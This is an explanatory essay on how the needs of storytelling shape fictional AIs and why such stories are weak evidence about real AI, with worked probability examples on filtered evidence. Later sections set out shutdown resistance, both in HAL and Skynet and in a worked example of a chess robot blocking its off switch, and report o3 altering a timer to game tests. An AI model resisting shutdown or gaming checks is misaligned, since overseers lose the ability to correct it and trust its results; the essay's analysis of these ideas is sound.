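# How the Conventions of Storytelling Distort Fictional Depictions of AI

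## The argument that stories about AI are not evidence about AI

Between 1990 and 2007, a few writers on the future of technology argued that the needs of storytelling largely shape fictional artificial intelligences (AIs), such as Isaac Asimov's robots, HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the machines that make war on humanity in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. They also argued that it is a mistake to draw conclusions about real AI from these characters. The argument applies to friendly robots as well as murderous ones, and people can accept it whether they think AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

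Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to work on the safe design of smarter-than-human machines, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He writes that when he brings up advanced AI, the other person asks more than half the time whether he means something like the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He answers that he tries to avoid "the logical fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence". Some people then defend the comparison. They don't claim that the films are true, but they argue that a science-fiction writer has already put effort into imagining the future and that this work shouldn't be thrown away. Their defence is reasonable on its face, and he spends the rest of the essay replying to it.

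### From good-story bias to fictional evidence

The physicist and novelist John Cramer had made part of the case seventeen years earlier, while writing about nanotechnology. In "Technology Fiction", an essay in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No. 8* (1990), he argued that good storytelling and accurate prophecy are incompatible in basic ways. Science fiction had repeatedly depicted the aftermath of a global nuclear war that never came, he noted, and to his knowledge no story had foreseen AIDS, the thaw behind the Iron Curtain or leveraged buyouts. He was giving his impression as a reader, not a count, and a fair test would also include the genre's successful predictions.

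In *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its prospects, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) asks whether psychological biases distort people's sense of which ones are realistic. He notes that much of what people hear about the future comes as entertainment. If television, films and novels therefore shape their intuitions about it, he reasons, they will overrate the futures that make good stories, because those futures feel familiar. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. His example is a film that nobody makes and that "wouldn't be much fun to watch", in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes its place. He thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than a story in which human heroes drive off an army of robots.

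Bostrom suggests correcting for the bias by raising one's credence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones, which might also raise the total probability one assigns to disaster. He does not measure the bias but says that it "could be quite powerful", and he describes the data on how people misjudge risk in general as ambiguous.

The same paper includes an undramatic AI scenario. Bostrom imagines people asking a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. There is no war and the machine bears no grudge. Its makers gave it the wrong goal. This is now called misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bostrom put the scenario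 fourth in a list of sudden ends for intelligent life on Earth, ordered roughly by probability.

LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, later gave Bostrom's term a slightly different sense. LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* applies it to people who shape their own predictions to sound good as stories, so it can affect even a forecaster who watches no films. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. An editor added this detail only in November 2021, according to the page history, so the date is less certain than that of the essay, which appeared on 16 October 2007.

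The entry defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected to write fiction. Invention by itself does little harm. A safety engineer also invents accidents, but she picks ones that are likely or would do serious damage, whereas a novelist picks ones that will hold a reader's attention.

### What Yudkowsky claims

Yudkowsky makes several separate complaints, and a reader can accept some and reject others. One, which he takes from Bostrom, is that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, so even the most diligent science-fiction writer is a storyteller first. Few people who know the genre would disagree. *Shamans of Small*, a Scientific American article on science fiction, likewise warns against treating serious prediction as the genre's central role.

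Stories differ in how much evidence they provide, though. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that academics mostly avoid the further future and that most discussion of it takes place in science fiction. He singles out hard science fiction, a small subset whose authors try hard to be realistic, and a loosely connected community that tries to make projections consistent with the best understanding of the world. If Hanson is right, someone who dismisses all fiction also dismisses much of the careful thinking about the further future.

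Yudkowsky's next complaint applies to careful authors too. A story follows one line of events, while a forecaster has to spread probability over many, and no writer can do both. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters. The weapon is a titanium Space Sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 percent, with the other 5 percent left to outcomes too minor to list. Even the hero's identity is uncertain. An author can write a character who doesn't know something, but still has to decide which weapon the hero carries.

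Each detail an author adds makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. Ten independent details that each have an 80 percent chance of being right have only about an 11 percent chance of all being right. A short label such as "the *Matrix* scenario" then makes all of a story's details feel like a single idea. A large collection of stories could make up for this only if the number of stories about each outcome were proportional to its probability, and good-story bias is a reason to think it is not.

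Yudkowsky makes another objection in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. He treats the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, meaning that its odds before any evidence are about 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to about 1 to 4, which is enough to make the idea worth discussing, and seven more would bring them to 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to pick out the right hypothesis from the possible ones. Someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step and wants to debate the idea without the evidence that would make it worth discussing.

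The figures are illustrative. The argument applies only when nothing except the film has singled out this scenario, which is not always the case. Someone may worry about AI because of reasoning like Bostrom's about mistaken goals, and mention *The Matrix* only as shorthand. Their worry is much less specific than the plot, and it has support that does not come from films. But they make the same mistake if they also expect the film's capsules and war.

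Yudkowsky also objects that films set the terms of discussions about AI. Professional negotiators know, he says, that controlling the terms of a debate very nearly means controlling its outcome. In a debate over gun control, for example, the speaker for the gun lobby does not want the host to introduce him as a "shooting freak". People who start from *The Matrix* picture robot armies beating humanity after a long struggle, and they ask who will win and who ought to. They tend not to ask how many kinds of mind an AI might have, how far the future depends on initial conditions, how predictable something smarter than its makers could be, or whether anyone is trying to do something about the problem. Journalists, he adds, ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child, and either answer accepts a film as the starting point.

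Films also affect judgement in a subtler way, through memory, even when audiences don't believe them. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, when nuclear war breaks out in the Terminator story. Yet when Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on another planet. Psychologists use the term availability for the tendency to give too much weight to examples that come to mind easily. Viewers also form categories from what they see on screen. After watching the Borg, the fictional cyborgs of *Star Trek*, they expect anyone with a computer in the brain to be cold and to walk with heavy mechanical steps.

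Yudkowsky has caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. In a discussion of machine intelligence, somebody argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge did not expect brain implants to raise intelligence much, since Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was defending a fictional character as if he were real. Cramer had already noticed that the novel's characters are in suspended animation during the explosion of technology that Vinge expected, so Vinge never has to describe it. How powerful the survivors seem may depend more on the needs of a murder mystery than on any forecast.

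Yudkowsky thinks stories do the most damage when other people's images stop readers from forming their own. He borrows Robert Pirsig's anecdote about a student who could write nothing about the town of Bozeman because she was trying to repeat things she had heard, and had heard nothing worth repeating. It had not occurred to her to look for herself. Similarly, a commenter on the essay's LessWrong page had collected science-fiction stories about enhancing human thinking, and was surprised by how few useful ideas they held about its effects. Like the claims about memory and framing, this one rests on the testimony of observant people, and Yudkowsky cites no experiment on film audiences.

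These complaints explain why Yudkowsky disagrees with Bostrom about the remedy. He accepts that fiction has specific distortions, but he thinks correcting for them is not enough. Someone who starts with the Terminator and allows for Hollywood by removing the metal skeleton and some of the malice is still reasoning from the Terminator. He wants people to start instead by considering what they know and cannot know, widening their margins of error, and asking which questions matter.

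Yudkowsky accepts that fiction carries some information. Vinge's choice to depict Tunç as crippled is a fact about Vinge, who may or may not have been giving his best forecast, and Yudkowsky is willing to give that choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". The appropriate weight depends on why authors make the choices they do.

### What a story has to do

The dramatic filter is the set of requirements that a story must meet before anyone writes, buys or remembers it. They determine which imagined AIs reach an audience. Theorists of drama described most of these requirements without considering machines. Aristotle's *Poetics*, from the fourth century BC, gives the general principle that a poet should prefer a convincing impossibility to an unconvincing possibility, which suits playwriting but is terrible advice for forecasting.

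Aristotle also gives the best defense of fiction as a source of knowledge. He thought poetry more philosophical than history because it shows what a certain kind of person would probably or necessarily do. This defense works as long as the poet knows that kind of person. No writer yet has the experience of superintelligence that Greek dramatists had of proud men and wronged wives.

Modern screenwriting manuals put conflict first. Syd Field's *Screenplay* (1979), which became a standard textbook, teaches that all drama is conflict, and Robert McKee argues in *Story* (1997) that a protagonist can be only as interesting as the forces that oppose him. An AI that does its job without incident gives a writer no conflict to work with. Characters also need motives that the audience can understand. Field tells writers to decide what the main character wants to achieve and then put obstacles in the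 way, and the audience needs to understand what the opponent wants as well. Cramer adds that characters cannot be much more intelligent than their author.

The opponent must also be beatable. McKee warns that audiences have no patience with a protagonist who cannot get what he wants, and Cramer similarly says that giving technology too much power removes the suspense. People have to matter to the outcome. Aristotle's tragic hero falls through his own error, and spectators fear for him because he is like them. If engineers settled everything years earlier when they chose a training method, the hero has nothing left to decide.

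Cramer also says that a writer has to concentrate on a few people, while a real technological revolution has thousands of key players. He discusses Leo Frankowski's 1987 novel *Copernick's Rebellion*, which avoids the problem by putting a whole technology in the hands of two clever men. AI makes the problem worse because it is hard to write parts for several thousand identical agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, and thousands of instances, or running copies, of the same model can run at once.

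Plays and films must give the audience something to see. Aristotle counts spectacle among the six parts of tragedy, although he thinks it has the least to do with the poet's art, and Field defines a screenplay as a story told with pictures. The last requirement is a time limit. Aristotle observes that tragedy tries to keep within a single revolution of the sun, and he says a plot should be short enough for the audience to remember. Screenwriters get a similar effect from a deadline, the "ticking clock".

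None of these requirements applies to every story. Samuelson (1993), in *Modes of Extrapolation*, calls science fiction "distinctly formulaic", but a novelist needs no pictures, and Aristotle himself set no time limit on epic poetry. The requirements are strongest for expensive films that must please a very large audience. Two of the three examples people offer Yudkowsky, the Terminator series and *The Matrix*, are such films.

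## How selection changes what a story can tell us

Selected evidence can still be useful, and probability theory offers a way to work out how useful. Filtered evidence is evidence that reaches people because someone or something selected it, so its weight depends on the selection rule. LessWrong's entry on *Filtered Evidence* uses a narrower definition, in which somebody picks the evidence because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Defence lawyers do that, but film studios mostly don't, since the people who buy scripts care about ticket sales and may have no opinion about AI. The calculation is the same in both cases because it depends on which reports get through and how often, not on the motive for selecting them.

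### Why the speaker's rule matters

Yudkowsky gives an example in his September 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

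We can work this out with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A coin that favours heads lands heads with probability 2/3, and one that favours tails does so with probability 1/3. For the claim that the coin favours heads, a head therefore has a ratio of 2 and a tail has a ratio of 1/2. The ratios for separate flips multiply, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. Because the two biases start out equally likely, the combined ratio is also the final odds that the coin favours heads.

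Suppose the speaker decided before the first flip to report flips 4, 6 and 9, however they landed. The three heads then count in full, so the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, the odds are 8 to 1, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 8/9, or about 89 percent.

If the speaker instead names every head, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, so the ratio is 8 × (1/2)<sup>7</sup> = 8/128 = 1/16. The probability is then 1/17, or about 6 percent, although the speaker has said the same words.

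A speaker might also name three heads, picked at random, whenever the ten flips produce at least three. The statement then shows only that there were at least three heads. The positions of the heads don't matter, because any three positions are equally likely with either coin. A coin that favours heads produces at least three with probability 58,848/59,049, or 99.7 percent, and a coin that favours tails does so with probability 41,385/59,049, or 70.1 percent. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.42, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 1.42/2.42, or 59 percent. If the speaker instead reads out the first three heads and then stops, we also learn that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails, which lowers the ratio to 8/64 and the probability to 11 percent.

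Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, points out that a listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report will never be misled by it, but one who is wrong about the rule can be badly misled. If a coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, 10,000 flips will produce about 100 tails, and a reporter who mentions only those can make the coin look biased towards tails without lying.

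A listener therefore has to condition on the fact that someone made the report under some rule, as well as on its content. To condition on something is to update one's probabilities on the assumption that it is true. In the well-known Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

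A listener can safely ignore the rule and take a report at face value only if the speaker was equally likely to make that report in every situation where it is true. The speaker who chose flips 4, 6 and 9 in advance meets this condition and the others don't. Grünwald and Halpern show in *Updating Probabilities* that reports don't often meet it. They also note that a listener often doesn't know the rule, and may not realise it matters until after hearing the report.

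### Counting stories

Looking at hundreds of films instead of one does not remove the bias, because some endings are more likely than others to reach the public. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten published stories about a war between people and AI end in human victory, and that writers have ideas for both endings but a victory is more likely than a defeat to be published. The odds of victory among published stories are then the odds among writers' ideas multiplied by how many times more likely a victory is to be published. Dividing the published odds by that ratio gives the odds among the ideas.

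Suppose nine in ten of the stories that reach the public are victories, which is odds of 9 to 1. If victories are 21 times likelier than defeats to reach the public, the odds among the original ideas were 9 to 21, so only 30 percent were victories. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 ideas are victories and 700 are defeats. If 21 percent of the victories and 1 percent of the defeats reach the public, the public sees 63 victories and 7 defeats. If victories are only 4 times likelier to reach the public, the odds among the ideas were 9 to 4, so 69 percent were victories.

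| Advantage of victories in reaching the public | Victories among published stories | Victories among writers' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 4 times likelier | 90% | 69% |
| 9 times likelier | 90% | 50% |
| 21 times likelier | 90% | 30% |

Every row fits the published stories equally well. Reading ten thousand more stories would make the 90 percent figure more precise but wouldn't help anyone tell which row is right. This problem is general, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when people don't know enough about the selection to correct for it exactly.

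Scientists face a similar difficulty with published research, since journals may prefer significant or surprising results. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, covers ways to detect and measure this preference, including systematically repeating published studies. Repeating a study helps because researchers can report the result whichever way it comes out. Nobody can repeat a story about the future in this way. The nearest equivalent would be an archive of rejected scripts and manuscripts, which would show how much publishers and studios favour victories but would omit ideas that writers abandoned before submitting them.

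Even a perfect correction for selection would recover only what writers imagine. If 30 percent of their ideas were victories, that figure would be like an opinion poll of people who write about AI wars, and their ideas may not match reality at all. No writer has seen a war with a superintelligence. Writers also borrow from one another, so fifty stories that descend from one successful film are closer to one opinion than to fifty. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he calls *The Matrix* an "example" and later adds that it isn't one, since nobody has observed the events in it.

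### Where the selection happens

The advantage of 21 or 4 in these calculations represents several selections in a row. Walter Lippmann wrote in 1922 that a newspaper, by the time it reaches the reader, is "the result of a whole series of selections" (quoted in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026). A story about AI goes through at least four selections.

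Before a story about AI can reach an audience, a writer has to imagine it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that hard science fiction writers came to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to minds they could not describe. Futures behind that wall rarely become ideas for stories. The writer then has to turn the idea into a plot, and drops it if it has no conflict or leaves the characters with nothing to do. Next, a publisher or studio has to pay for the story. A short story costs little to print, so a magazine can risk an ending that would scare off the backers of an expensive film. Finally, audiences have to remember the story. The people who bring up the Terminator with Yudkowsky are recalling a few titles out of a very large number.

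These advantages multiply, so a mild preference at each stage can produce a strong one overall. If each of the four stages favours victories by a factor of about 2.1, the total is about 21. If the factor is about 1.4, the total is about 4. The same mix of stories could therefore come from writers who mostly imagine defeat, if the factor is about 2.1, or from writers who mostly imagine victory, if it is about 1.4. Nobody has measured this factor for stories about AI.

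Having many storytellers doesn't solve the problem either. Davis explains that if one reporter has an unusual bias, her reports will differ from everyone else's and listeners can allow for it. But if all the reporters work under the same pressures, their reports will agree and still be wrong, even when everyone is honest. Screenwriters learn from similar manuals and sell to similar buyers, so their agreement about how an AI would behave is weak evidence that one would behave that way.

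Farina and colleagues tested in the laboratory how well people correct for selection when they know about it. In their two-player game, the sender knows a hidden value and sees noisy clues to it. She can show the receiver some of these clues but cannot invent any, and she earns more when the receiver guesses higher. The receiver earns more for guessing accurately. Senders could show at most one clue or at most three, from a pool that was either no larger than that limit or contained 10 or 50 clues.

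Receivers rightly became more sceptical as the pool grew, since a sender with 50 clues can nearly always find a flattering one. But their guesses were still too high. Their mistakes were about as large for clues that senders had selected as for clues that senders had held back, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

The experiment is only a partial guide to film audiences. Its senders wanted to push the receiver in one direction, whereas a novelist may not care what readers conclude about AI. But the receivers knew the size of the pool and how many clues the sender could show, while a person who has seen *The Terminator* has no idea how many other futures writers considered and abandoned. Audiences who are told that a story is fiction learn that someone made it up, but not which way the selection runs or how strong it is.

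### Three rules for discounting a story

Readers who can't measure the filter can still reason about the features that pass through it. They learn almost nothing about an author's views from a feature the filter requires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that authors who expect people to keep control of AI let the heroes win in 98 percent of their published stories, and authors who expect people to lose control do so in 95 percent, because very few buyers want the heroes to lose. A human victory is then 98/95, or 1.03, times as likely from an optimist as from a pessimist. A reader who began undecided about the author ends up 51 percent confident that the author is an optimist.

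A reader can learn a little about an author's view from a feature the author keeps against the filter. With the same numbers, pessimists end 5 percent of their stories in defeat and optimists 2 percent. Pessimists are therefore 2.5 times as likely to write a defeat, and reading one raises the reader's confidence that the author is a pessimist from 50 to 71 percent. An example from Grünwald and Halpern shows why reluctance is informative. The authorities will execute two of three prisoners, and the first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. He knows that the jailer never names the third prisoner if he can avoid it. If the jailer names the third prisoner anyway, the second must be the one who will live, so the first knows that he will die.

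Authors are less predictable than that jailer. One may choose a bleak ending to shock people or to leave room for a sequel. The market matters too, because a happy ending goes against the filter in a magazine that specialises in bleak stories. The reader has also learned only about the author's views, which may be wrong. If authors' views about AI are right 60 percent of the time, a 71 percent chance that this author is a pessimist should raise an undecided reader's confidence that people will lose control of AI to only about 54 percent.

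Discounting a story means returning to the view one held before the story had any influence, not adopting the opposite view. Suppose someone gave a violent AI takeover a 10 percent chance before she saw any films about it and a 30 percent chance afterwards. If she decides that the films were no evidence, she should return to 10 percent. If she drops to 2 percent because the idea sounds like a film plot, she is still treating films as evidence, now against a takeover. Bostrom's advice to correct for good-story bias by lowering one's credence in dramatic futures is sound as long as it only reverses an increase that stories caused.

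A report of heads can sometimes be evidence against a coin that favours heads. If the listener knows that the speaker names every head, hearing that three flips were heads lowers the probability of such a coin from 50 percent to 6 percent, because the flips the speaker doesn't mention must be tails. But writers and studios don't film every dramatic future that is likely and leave out the rest, so we can't infer much about what will happen from the existence of a robot-war film or the lack of a film about some quieter disaster.

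Few people have a prior to return to, because they saw the films before they had any view about AI. They have to build one from reasons that don't depend on stories, such as how developers train AI systems and what those systems have done so far. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice that people start from what they know.

### What a filtered story is still worth

A knowledgeable author's choices do count for something. Inferring Vinge's own view of brain implants from Tunç Blumenthal's modest powers in *Marooned in Realtime* isn't silly. Vinge taught at a university and had thought hard about superhuman intelligence, so if he had been free to make Tunç as capable as he liked, his choice would have been a clue to what he believed.

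Vinge's 1993 essay lists four ways in which people might create greater-than-human intelligence, including a link between computers and their users so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent. He thinks that amplifying human intelligence is probably "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than building an AI from nothing. The inference from Tunç therefore leads to roughly the opposite of what Vinge wrote in the essay. He could have changed his mind after the novel came out in 1986. But the murder-mystery plot gave him reason to limit Tunç whatever he thought about implants, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The essay also gives a range of dates, which the novel's plot has no room for. Vinge writes that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

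*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, a blog post by dkl9 (2023), defends filtered reports more generally. Someone who has decided on a conclusion in advance still has to find convincing arguments for it, which is usually harder when the conclusion is false. A convincing case is therefore some evidence for its conclusion, whatever the motives of the person making it. This defence applies only partly to fiction, because storytellers need to hold people's interest more than they need sound reasoning, and an exciting story about a false future may be no harder to write than one about a true future. It works better for authors whose readers complain about mistakes, as readers of hard science fiction often do.

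Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing two sides. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes the theory that either the prosecution or the defence will have a motive to present any given fact, so the court sees everything. Fiction has no equivalent process. Friendly and murderous robots both make good characters, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to film an AI that works for ten years and causes only small problems.

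Yudkowsky also warns in that essay against dismissing whatever one dislikes by saying "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." Nearly all information has been filtered, including newspaper reports, scientific papers and companies' statements about their own AI systems, so one could make this objection to almost anything. He argues that someone hearing one side of an unfamiliar question for the first time has good reason to be wary, because there may be strong facts on the other side that nobody has mentioned. But someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the subject already, including the best points in favour of her own view. She has no reason to suppose that further facts would rescue that view, so the argument is no weaker for having been filtered.

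A reader can avoid misusing selection as a reason to discount stories by first identifying what was selected for and how that biases the stories, then applying the same discount to stories she likes. This rules out a common reply in debates about AI. When Bostrom argues that a machine with a badly chosen goal could kill people while pursuing it, some listeners call this science fiction. The needs of plots explain why films are full of killer machines, but they have no bearing on whether his reasoning about goals is correct.

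## Stories need conflict, so the AI gets human motives

A plot needs conflict, and the audience has to understand the opponent. When the opponent is an AI, the writer must decide what it wants and convey that quickly, often in a line or two of dialogue. The fastest way is to give it a motive that needs no explanation because everyone in the audience already has it, such as fear of death, pride, resentment, love or the wish to escape confinement.

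Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, repeats Yudkowsky's example of pulp science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too. Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be even less like ours than the alien's, because an alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and an AI need not care about any of them. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. A film about that machine would have to explain why counting sand leads it to hurt anyone.

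### What four famous machines want

Skynet, the military computer in the Terminator films, wants to stay alive. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the US government puts it in charge of strategic defence, and it becomes self-aware within weeks. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back and kill its enemies in America. This makes sense as self-defence. Skynet then spends decades exterminating the survivors and sends machines back in time to kill a woman, and later her son. Self-defence could explain some of this too, since survivors who fight back are still a threat, but in the early films Skynet has no stated plans for the world once people are gone.

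Agent Smith in *The Matrix* (1999) is a program that polices the simulated world in which machines keep most of humanity. He has captured Morpheus, a rebel leader, and wants the access codes to Zion, the last human city. His job is enough to explain the interrogation, but the film also gives him a personal motive. He sends his colleagues away and takes out his earpiece. According to Scott Manning's *Smith Interrogates Morpheus Transcript*, he then calls the simulation "this zoo, this prison", complains about the smell of human beings and insists that he must get free. Removing the earpiece also helps the heroes, because Smith doesn't hear that they are attacking the building.

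Ava, the robot in Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to leave the house where her maker, Nathan, keeps her locked up. Nathan has invited a programmer called Caleb to assess her, and Caleb discovers that Nathan plans to wipe her memory when he upgrades her. She lets Caleb believe she loves him. He reprograms the locks, and she kills Nathan and leaves Caleb trapped inside. Her affection may be only a means of escape, since Nathan says he chose Caleb because he would probably try to free her, and that the real test was whether she would use him. Yet in the last scene she goes to a busy city junction she had wanted to see, although she has nobody left to deceive. She seems to want freedom for its own sake, as a human prisoner would.

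HAL 9000 runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). When the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole can't find an antenna fault that he reported, they shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him. HAL reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. He explains that the mission "is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". HAL says he is afraid only later, while Bowman is removing his modules.

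### Resisting shutdown without fear

HAL's explanation is close to one that researchers later worked out for machines with no feelings. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he chose chess because another speaker at the conference, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines.

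A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew understands this argument and explains it to his friends, while adults in Omohundro's audiences have stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom developed the "instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, because these are useful for a wide range of ultimate goals in a wide range of situations. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by still being around, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival.

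Suppose a robot gets one point for every game it wins and cares about nothing else. By noon it has 50 points and expects to win 50 more games by evening. Its owner then reaches for the off switch. If the robot does nothing, it ends the day with 50 points. If it tries to block the switch, with an 80 percent chance of success, it can expect 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90. So it tries to block the switch, even though it doesn't dislike its owner, whose wishes aren't part of the calculation.

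Small changes to the example reverse the result. If the robot loses 45 points for interfering, it can expect only 45 points from blocking the switch and does better by letting the owner turn it off. If only games played before noon earn points, it gains nothing by staying on. And if it can't represent switches and owners, it can't plan around them. Ordinary chess programs are like this, because they search through moves on a board and have no representation of the computer they run on.

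Omohundro made his argument easier to mock by using chess as an example. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, recasts it as a claim that people should fear even simple chess algorithms, which might one day torture grandmasters. This objection is fair for chess programs but weak for systems that can plan in the world around them.

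Bostrom objects instead to the word "drives", which he thinks wrongly suggests that the machine feels an urge the way a person feels hunger. He points out that most people in modern societies have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

He also argues that a software agent has more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve itself. Software can copy itself, so losing one machine may do it little harm, but if someone rewrites its goals, no later version will pursue the old ones. Films seldom build a plot around this, probably because audiences already understand the fear of death.

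The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis of instrumental convergence by applying decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that give them more choices later. He doesn't find biases towards the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. An agent that lets someone switch it off usually gives up later choices, so the bias towards having more choices can still favour staying on, though other considerations may outweigh it. How strongly an actual AI resists shutdown would depend on what it is trying to do and what its developers have trained it to avoid.

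HAL meets the conditions of the argument. He has a future goal, foresees that disconnection would prevent him from pursuing it, and controls the doors and the air. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, adds that HAL's makers built him to report information accurately and then ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. With the crew dead, he would no longer have to lie. HAL is misaligned because his makers gave him careless instructions.

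Kubrick's advisers included Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, so the film may have been influenced by people who were thinking about real machines. But the plot also needs HAL to seem trustworthy in the first half and deadly in the second, and a machine that kills out of loyalty to its job can be both. Clarke and Kubrick therefore had a reason to choose this motive whether or not it was realistic. HAL illustrates Omohundro's argument well but is very weak evidence for it.

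### Steven Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover make the same mistake as the pulp artist. In a 2015 essay for the website *Edge* he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans are both clever and domineering because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Machines are designed by engineers, and he argues that being clever would not make a machine want to depose its makers. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he adds that women are an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer.

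Bostrom agrees that a clever machine need not want power for its own sake. His "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any ultimate goal. Pinker's objection works well against Smith, whose disgust makes little sense in a program written to keep order, and against Skynet's long war on humanity. It does not work against the chess robot, which has no wish to dominate anyone and resists its owner only because the owner is about to stop it playing.

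In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also considers scenarios in which machines cause disaster by pursuing a badly stated goal. He calls them self-refuting because they require people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that can rewire human brains but can't work out what its makers meant. He argues that weighing conflicting goals sensibly is part of intelligence.

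When he discusses the AI, he confuses understanding a wish with caring about it. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still predict and plan as well as anyone. Likewise, a machine could know exactly what its makers intended and still pursue whatever goals its training gave it.

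Pinker's argument is stronger when it concerns the people who build AI. The instrumental argument explains why a machine might resist, but it doesn't show that anyone would build such a machine, fail to notice the problem and let it control something important. That depends on how well developers test and restrict their systems, and there is now some evidence about this.

### What goes wrong with real agents

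METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on some of its tests. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 altered the timer so that the program appeared fast whatever its real speed. It cheated in about 30 percent of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks where it could see the scoring code, and in under 1 percent on a broader set of tasks. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had intended this behaviour, and it answered no every time. This is a small-scale example of the machine that Pinker finds absurd, one that knows what people meant and does something else.

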